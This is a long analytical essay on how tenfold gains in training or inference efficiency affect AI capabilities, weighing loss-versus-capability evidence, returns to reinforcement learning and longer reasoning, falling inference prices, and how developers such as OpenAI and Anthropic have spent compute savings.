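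Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects smaller falls to bring larger leaps in intelligence as loss approaches its floor. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then removes 48% of the reducible loss, and going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes another 44%, although the second fall is less than half as large. With a floor of 0.30, the same two falls would remove 25% and 15%. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is, so it can't yet tell which case is closer to the truth. Removing a given share of the reducible loss also doesn't guarantee any particular gain in ability.

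A bigger weakness is that OpenAI matched abilities to levels of loss only after seeing both. Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which level. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts the account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows cause and effect. Almost everything about AI models improves over time, so loss would fall as mathematical ability rose even if something else caused much of the improvement.

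One such cause already known is step-by-step reasoning. It greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce perplexity at all, which Pachocki lists as a drawback of the measure.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, put much more weight on this drawback in a reply on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

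Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports these figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.2% in loss but by 22 points in capability, almost the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the public index. Anthropic's scores don't seem unusual, since Epoch AI itself gives o1 and o3 about 143 and 147. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's own models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

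Estimates for the public index suggest that ten times the compute adds 7 to 15 points. At that rate, a developer would need about 30 to 1,400 times the compute to gain 22 points by scaling alone. Reinforcement learning can therefore achieve a lot with loss almost unchanged, though part of the gain comes from o3 writing much more text before it answers.

The table is weaker evidence against Pachocki than it first appears. Its only two models without reasoning training are GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 has a 3% lower loss and scores 10 points higher. Better post-training in the months between the releases may explain some of that gain, but the comparison is consistent with loss mattering a great deal when the later stages of training are similar. GPT-4.5 scores below o3 because it lacks reasoning training, which is a reason to measure both pretraining and reasoning training.

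*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities "but not an upper bound". A model that predicts text very well will have at least a certain level of ability, and reinforcement learning can then raise it far above that level. Kaplan also notes that only the shapes of different companies' loss curves can be compared, not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

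### A long flat stretch, then a sudden fall

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models released since 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The industry's models improved faster during the slow period than before it, even though OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with a base model that was hardly better at prediction. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's time horizons also began to lengthen faster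 in October 2024.

The fast period is harder to explain, because a sevenfold acceleration should have shown up in every measure of ability if loss were the main limit on ability. According to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR finds a break in the trend for OpenAI's perplexity but not for the ECI or a second capability index, the MCI. In a research note that has had less review than its usual reports, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. One model might predict each token better while another gains more from a long chain of reasoning, and the two could end up with the same score.

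The sudden fall may have a fairly ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a large stock of unused compute. If so, the acceleration is partly a delayed effect of earlier work, and its pace is weak evidence of what each further gain in efficiency will bring.

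Some of the pattern may also come from the measurement. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact, and Mowshowitz, who doubts this, says that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the log-perplexity of a model that predicts the text equally well would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 could then reflect a real improvement on GPT-4, unless OpenAI corrected for the change. The change would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if all three use the same tokeniser.

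Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokeniser and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the two companies train their models differently after pretraining, comparing the finished models on a wide range of tasks would give a fair idea of how much ability can vary between models with similar log-perplexity.

### Predicting test scores

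Even without reinforcement learning, scores on a particular test would be hard to predict from loss. Suppose each task on a test has 100 steps, and one mistake means failing the task. A model with 95% accuracy per step would pass 0.6% of the tasks, one with 99% would pass 37%, and one with 99.9% would pass 90%. As accuracy improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time, rises sharply and then levels off. Someone who knew only the weakest models' scores could hardly predict when the rise would begin.

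Each test is therefore useful for comparing models only within a limited range of ability. Magic's two models were evidently within that range for competition maths, since the one with 9% lower loss solved more than twice as many problems. On much easier or much harder problems, the same difference in loss could have changed the score by only a point or two.

Forecasters often avoid this problem by using an intermediate measure of general ability. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) first uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. It then uses that rating to predict how well the model will do at fixing software, hacking and AI research engineering. It gives a low and a high forecast for each task, depending on how much effort developers put into the prompts and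 tools around the model. This effort is another source of variation that loss can't measure.

Forecasts based on release dates can be useful for planning, but they don't help much in estimating the effect of a tenfold efficiency gain, because many things change between releases, including compute, data, algorithms and reinforcement learning. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to train models with and without the efficiency gain, give them the same post-training and test them on the same tasks. Magic's comparison is fairly close to this, although it varies the amount of compute rather than the method.

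### Returns to reinforcement-learning compute

The best-documented case is the step from o1 to o3, for which OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in compute. The two models' nearly identical losses suggest that little or none of the increase went into pretraining. If OpenAI's figure refers to training, o3's later training stages used at least ten times as much compute as o1's. o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 on AECI and about 4.5 points higher on Epoch AI's public index. That is slightly below the 7 to 15 points for ten times the compute overall.

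The gain of about one standard deviation in competitive programming and maths is more impressive. A program can check answers in both subjects, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning, while the index covers a broader set of tests. How much reinforcement learning helps therefore depends heavily on the test. Even the smaller numbers may overstate the effect of compute alone, because o3 came out four months after o1 and OpenAI had presumably improved its methods as well.

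The first use of reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have brought a larger gain than later increases in its use. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four numbers in a single turn when it had to answer immediately, while R1, a reasoning version of the same model, could add more than 100. Reasoning models also differ widely from each other. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. On the simple formula, GPT-5 would be making one lasting mistake in nearly 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in about 540.

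The fastest gains from reinforcement learning may also be impossible to repeat. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 99-fold while only doubling the total. Reinforcement learning then uses as much compute as the rest of training, and it can't keep growing faster than the whole budget for long. Progress in 2024 and 2025 may have depended partly on this one-off expansion. Better methods could still make each unit of reinforcement learning more productive.

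### A saving in one stage of training

Efficiency gains like Magic's apply to pretraining, so their effect on total compute depends on how a developer divides it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If 90 out of 100 units go to pretraining and 10 to reinforcement learning, a tenfold saving in pretraining reduces the total to 19, about a fivefold saving. If the developer divides its compute equally, the total falls only to 55, less than a twofold saving. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of compute, the same gain in pretraining reduces the total by less.

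Better pretraining may become more valuable because it gives reinforcement learning more correct attempts to learn from. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one of every 1,000 attempts. If training allows 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 6%, and otherwise the model has no correct attempt to learn from. If better pretraining raises the success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to 47%. The improvement from 0.1% to 1% would look negligible on a test, but it makes nearly eight times as many problems like this usable for training.

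Pachocki's view is roughly that pretraining creates latent abilities and later training draws them out. On that view, a flat loss curve would eventually limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, and the gains from GPT-4o to o3 drew on abilities that pretraining had already supplied. Kaplan's figures are consistent with this, since they show only that the limit was still some way off in 2025.

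A developer could also keep the same pretrained model and move the saved compute into reinforcement learning. With the 90-to-10 division, a tenfold saving in pretraining frees 81 units, which would increase reinforcement learning from 10 units to 91. If the step from o1 to o3 is a fair guide, that would add about 4 to 6 points to the model's capability score without lowering its loss.

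## What cheaper running of a model buys

Training a model with a tenth of the compute doesn't by itself reduce the compute needed to run it. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter in use, so the compute needed for an answer depends on the size of the model and the length of the answer. If a better optimiser produces the same 70-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the training compute, each answer takes as much compute as before.

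Using the saving to train a better model usually increases the compute needed for each answer. Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that ten times the training compute normally goes partly into a larger model, which takes about three times as much compute to run. A developer can instead reduce running costs by training a smaller model for longer. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold training saving would let a developer match Chinchilla's loss on the original training budget with a model about 4.5 times smaller. But that model would need more than 60 trillion tokens of text, nearly twice what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, unless the new method also let it learn more from each token.

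Other advances reduce the cost of inference directly, such as newer chips or software that stores a model's working memory more compactly. If these make every token ten times cheaper, a user can spend the same money to run ten copies of the model, make ten attempts at one problem, or have the model generate ten times as much reasoning.

### Ten copies

Running more copies of a model is the only use of extra compute that gives a proportional return. Epoch AI writes in an essay on increasing returns that twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies, which produce twice as much output. Ten copies of a model that translates contracts will translate ten times as many contracts as one copy, if there are enough to translate. The translations won't be any better, which is why Greenblatt's estimate counted copies separately from speed and quality.

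The three uses also draw on the same compute, so more for one leaves less for the others. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if a model needs more inference to perform well, its developer can serve fewer copies at once. After a tenfold saving, the compute that used to run one copy can run either ten copies or one copy that thinks ten times as long.

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

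### Ten attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a model has a small chance of succeeding on each attempt, giving it ten attempts helps almost as much as making it ten times as likely to succeed on one. Extra attempts help less as that chance rises. Real attempts also help less than fully independent ones would, because a model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again.

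The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but someone still has to identify which one. With a 1% success rate and no way to recognise a correct answer, picking one at random gives a 1% chance of being right, however many attempts there are. At the same success rate, if a mediocre checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about 17% of the answers it accepts will be correct, and extra attempts won't change that share.

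*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model of sampling and selection. Generating more candidate answers improves results more than using the same compute for training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

A model's score on a whole benchmark rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts it makes at each problem. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, reproduces results from an experiment called Large Language Monkeys, which ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points. One likely reason is that a benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty, so each increase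 lets the model solve another batch of them.

### Ten times as long to think

Reasoning models' scores tend to rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tokens they use doubles. Ord plots this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, using up to 30 times as many tokens added 28 percentage points, or 5.7 points per doubling and 19 points per tenfold increase. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, using more than ten times as many tokens added 15 points, or at most 4.5 points per doubling.

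Models from 2026 still gain from longer thinking. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of reasoning, compares models' performance at different thinking settings in log-odds. The six models that gained most, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, rose by about 0.6 to 0.9 from the low setting to the high one. On a question that a model gets right half the time, that would raise its chance to between 65% and 71%. *GIM* describes the gain as comparable to the gap between two frontier models. Averaged over models, moving from low to medium added 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems but only 0.17 on problems about satisfying constraints. The settings aren't fixed multiples of tokens, so the results don't show how much each doubling of thinking tokens adds.

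The gains eventually stop, at a point that depends on the task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 open models and found that scores on two easier maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500, levelled off at less than 10^16 FLOP per question. For a model with as many active parameters as V4 Pro, that is about 100,000 tokens. Scores on GPQA and the 2025 AIME, a US maths competition, levelled off at much larger budgets. In some cases extra thinking does harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that long reasoning is associated with models abandoning answers they had already got right.

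Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for changes over time in public test results. Newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they can use more tokens before their scores peak. But returns to additional tokens diminish in every half-year period, and the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend. The curves combine the best scores at each token budget, which come from different models, so they are rougher than curves that follow a single model.

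### The falling price of a fixed score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study of the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The study covers five benchmarks in science, maths and games of skill. For each date since 2023, it identifies the cheapest model that reaches the score, based on both the number of tokens the model uses and the price per token. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, averaged across the benchmarks.

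Their example from GPQA Diamond is more extreme. A version of OpenAI's o3 released in January 2025 scored 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall in cost. The 75% is adjusted for guessing, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains, and corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct.

The study holds ability constant, just as studies of training efficiency do. GPT-5.6 Luna is on the price curve because it matches what o3 could already do. If the best available model never improved again, the price of its score could still fall 13-fold a year as cheaper models caught up. Conversely, a new model could solve problems that no earlier model could solve at any price, so there would be no old price to compare. A 13-fold fall in price lets more people afford an ability and buy more copies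 or attempts, but it doesn't measure how fast the best ability is growing.

Prices also fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score and 32% a quarter two years later, which is equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit rather than cheaper computation.

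Training models specifically for well-known tests may exaggerate the fall in prices. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that prices fell faster on the tests without randomised elements, which are easier to prepare for. The estimate also assumes that a buyer switches to a cheaper model whenever one reaches the same score.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports much lower figures, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but shifted the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the estimate.

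| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Score on a test, counting tokens used | 13 times |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Score on a test, price per token only | 9 to 900 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Score on a combined index, counting tokens used | 73 times (median) |
| Zhu | Estimated quality, price per token | 2.1 times |
| Zhu | One completed task | No fall |

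Much of the disagreement probably arises because the estimates track prices paid by different customers. Someone who buys the cheapest model that can do a fixed task has seen enormous savings. A typical customer who moved to reasoning models may be paying as much per task as before, perhaps for better work.

### New results from very large amounts of inference

Cheaper inference can extend what AI is able to do when a computer can check the answers. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI published the agents' proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about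 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

At the same speed, a single agent would have taken a century to do that much work. If tokens cost $10 per million (an illustrative price), the run would have cost $1.3 million, and a tenfold fall in price would cut that to $130,000. Many more groups could then afford an attempt of that size, or OpenAI could try ten such problems for the same money.

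This is an exception to the rule that more copies only do more of the same work, because the agents shared results as they went instead of making 10,000 separate attempts at the same proof. But the run doesn't show how much of the success came from the quantity of inference. OpenAI used an unreleased model, and a weaker one might have failed even with a hundred times as many agents. The company had earlier run nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, but the problems were different, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much adding agents helps.

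Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a wrong proof wastes only the compute used to produce it. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated that when solutions are easy to check, developers could usefully apply up to a million times more inference compute to a problem. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics, and expected it to apply to few economically important tasks. When solutions were hard to check, they estimated a useful increase of about 28-fold.

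### Ord on the bill for longer thinking

Ord worries that AI progress has come to depend on spending that companies have to repeat with every use. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. He attributed part of the improvement to what reinforcement learning added with the number of tokens held constant, and the rest to letting the model write more.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
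|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME practice test | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but reasoning 30 times as long costs 30 times as much for every answer. In January 2025 Ord pointed out that o3's most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, while an untrained person would solve each puzzle for $3. He expected prices to fall about fourfold a year, which would close that gap in five years. At Roodman and Bye's rate it would take about two years and eight months.

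In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated what models cost per hour of human work on longer software tasks. He read the cost of each model's work off a METR chart and divided it by the time a person would need for the same task. At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs.

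Near GPT-5's limit, a 45-minute task cost about $10 and a two-hour task $240, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 24 times as much. At that rate, a tenfold price cut would only roughly double the length of task the model can complete for the same money. Ord suspects that OpenAI's prices on the chart may be several times too high, but this would not change the ratio if the error is the same throughout.

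Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that bigger jobs naturally take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours, so the important comparison is between AI's cost and that of a person doing the same work. The essay argues that a model's costs rise roughly in line with human costs up to some task length, and that better models extend this range. It suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, though its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. For work that is easy to check, it offers a guess that beyond this range, eight times the inference would double the feasible task length, which is close to the rate in Ord's GPT-5 figures.

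Ord's hourly costs already allow for the length of the task, so this reply doesn't rebut them. But they come from a small selection of models, and he calls the link at the models' cheapest points weak. *Think Fast* (2026) supports a milder version of his concern, finding that problems that take people ten times as long take roughly 15 times as many reasoning tokens. The token cost per human hour would therefore rise by about half, which a single year's fall in prices could easily offset.

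In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI accepts that new abilities often arrive with high running costs but doubts that the costs last. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million tokens to answer the same share, and the cost had fallen about threefold even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability generally falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also calls the evidence thin for Ord's claim, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that matching the gain from 100 times the inference takes 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute.

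Epoch AI and Ord are partly measuring different things. Epoch AI tracks the price of an ability after it first appears, while Ord looks at the price of the newest ability when it arrives. Both can be right if each new level of ability starts out expensive and then quickly gets cheap. In that case, a tenfold fall in inference costs would mostly let people afford the best models' existing abilities sooner.

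### Exchanging training for inference

More training and more inference both raise scores, so a developer can use less of one and more of the other. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that for most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. Conversely, cutting inference compute tenfold would take 10 to 100 times the training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simpler version of this tradeoff, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged.

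Ruiloba Portilla reports a measured rate for reasoning models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The models with a tenth of the training compute thus needed 14 times as many tokens, although the article gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller than either number, because models with more training tend to be larger and so use more compute per token. If they use three times as much per token, the less-trained models need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, so better methods may account for some of the gap.

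Two comparisons hold more things constant. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested copies of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 saved at different stages of pretraining, and made them reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to their answers. The later copies needed less inference to solve the same number of maths problems. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained five times as much from extra tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

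Inference compute can substitute for training compute only within a limited range. Once a model's score has levelled off, more inference compute won't make up for missing training, and only a better model will help. Within the range, the effects of the two kinds of compute multiply. In Epoch AI's example, a company that doubles either its training or its inference compute doubles its output, which implies that doubling both would quadruple it. A tenfold gain in each could then produce a hundred times as much work, though mostly of a kind the company's models could already do.

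Whether more training or longer thinking is cheaper depends on how heavily people use the model. Suppose training costs 70 units and serving users costs 30. Training ten times as much, which makes the model about three times as expensive to run, raises the total to about 795 units. Having the model think ten times as long raises it to 370. If training instead costs 30 and serving costs 70, more training is cheaper, at about 520 units compared with 730 for longer thinking. Ord says this second case is apparently the usual one for leading commercial models.

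A company can also plan for repeated attempts before it trains the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the number of attempts to the 2022 Chinchilla formula and holds the inference budget fixed, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. The best plan is to train a much smaller model on far more text than the original formula recommends. A developer who followed this plan would use a tenfold saving in training mainly to make each attempt cheaper.

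## Whether savings are spent on stronger models

A tenfold saving in training raises the best available ability only if a leading developer spends it on a better model.

### More developers at the old level, and better models on the old budget

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance of a model as

performance = f(h(spending))

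Here h is the number of operations that a sum of money buys, and f is the performance that those operations produce. A tenfold compute efficiency gain replaces f(x) with f(10x). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model from the same budget.

Suppose a small developer spends $10 million on training and a large one spends $100 million. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's ECI score, which is within the estimated range of 7 to 15.

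| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 120 | 130 |
| New method, same budgets | 130 | 140 |
| New method, large developer pockets its saving | 130 | 130 |

With the new method, the small developer can train a model that used to cost $100 million. The large developer now has a model that scores 140, so it is still 10 points ahead. If the large developer instead trains its old model for $10 million, the best score stays at 130, but two companies now have a model with that score.

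The example makes two assumptions that are not very realistic: that budgets stay fixed and that both developers get the full benefit of the method. If the method saves tenfold on the large run but only fourfold on the small one, the small developer reaches 126 and the gap widens to 14. Leading developers have also raised their budgets much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

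The gap between developers can also close. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so cheaper training lets more people build one but hardly improves the best. Under the 2020 scaling law, a tenfold efficiency gain lowers both developers' prediction error by 11%, so the gap between them also shrinks, but only by 11%. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a tiny lead can be worth a lot in fields such as trading, where the value comes from beating an opponent.

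### The DeepSeek dispute

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, an earlier model that DeepSeek said had cost less than $6 million to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Investors apparently reasoned that developers would need fewer chips if good models were this cheap to train.

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called the fall "baffling". He wrote that every leading company regularly finds efficiency gains, many of about 1.2 times, some of about 2 times and occasionally one of about 10 times. He gave an example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. After a tenfold gain, the 60% model would cost $10 million. If the pattern held, a company with $100 million could now reach 80%, and Amodei thinks it would try to, because more capable models are so valuable.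 Savings therefore end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models".

He also disputed that DeepSeek's saving was unusual. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He judged V3 to be worse than American models developed about a year earlier, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in compute. Together, these factors meant V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as those models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure.

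That figure covers only V3's training. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called it misleading because it left out research and experiments. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips, which would have cost around $1 billion.

Amodei was not a neutral observer, since his company competes with DeepSeek and his essay argues for stricter controls on chip exports to China. But his claim about savings can be checked against what developers did next.

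### What developers have bought since

AI companies bought far more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that it then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The price of renting an AI chip also rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that the need for chips was not falling.

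Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. When effective compute becomes ten times cheaper, total spending rises only if developers buy more than ten times as much. They evidently bought a lot more, but cheaper training may not be the reason. Developers also had much more revenue and investment, and might have bought as many chips without any gain in efficiency.

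Chips also serve customers, so the division of spending is better evidence than the total.

| Company and period | Research and development | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion |

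The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI, which drew on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. The 2025 figures are each half of a reported $16 billion total, because Epoch AI describes the split as roughly even. The Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the research figures include Anthropic's own use of Claude.

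Anthropic's spending on research and development rose about fivefold in a year, while its spending on serving customers rose 2.3-fold. At OpenAI, research's share of spending fell from nearly three-quarters to about half, though the amount spent on it still rose. Both companies therefore spent more on developing models while training methods were becoming more efficient. This fits Amodei's prediction rather than the market's, although OpenAI's spending on serving customers grew faster than its spending on research.

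### Bigger research budgets, but not much bigger training runs

Most research compute doesn't go into training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent 9.6% of its 2024 research compute budget on final training runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies with smaller budgets of $216 million and $141 million. The rest went on experiments, machine-written training data, and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

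If final runs take 10% of the research budget, making them ten times cheaper frees only 9% of it. Moving that money to experiments would increase spending on them by a tenth. A new method would free much more if it also made the experiments cheaper, which is plausible because many of them are training runs too.

Final training runs have grown more slowly than budgets. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Kaplan has said that most 2026 Claude models used under 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times what GPT-4 used in 2023.

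GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found a saving close to tenfold. In Epoch's illustrative figures, OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With new methods for training reasoning models, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a ninefold saving.

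OpenAI spent some of its savings on a better model, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at coding and other useful tasks. But GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI didn't spend all of the savings on that model. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So a looser version of Amodei's claim seems right: developers put their savings into the search for better models, and only partly into larger training runs.

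### What keeps a saving out of the next model

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time, experiments or data. Methods that work on a small model need testing again on a larger one, where each experiment takes more time and compute. Reinforcement learning also needs many suitable tasks, which people have to design or collect. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models were better than its own at coding, and a bigger pretraining run would have taken months. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered. It expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

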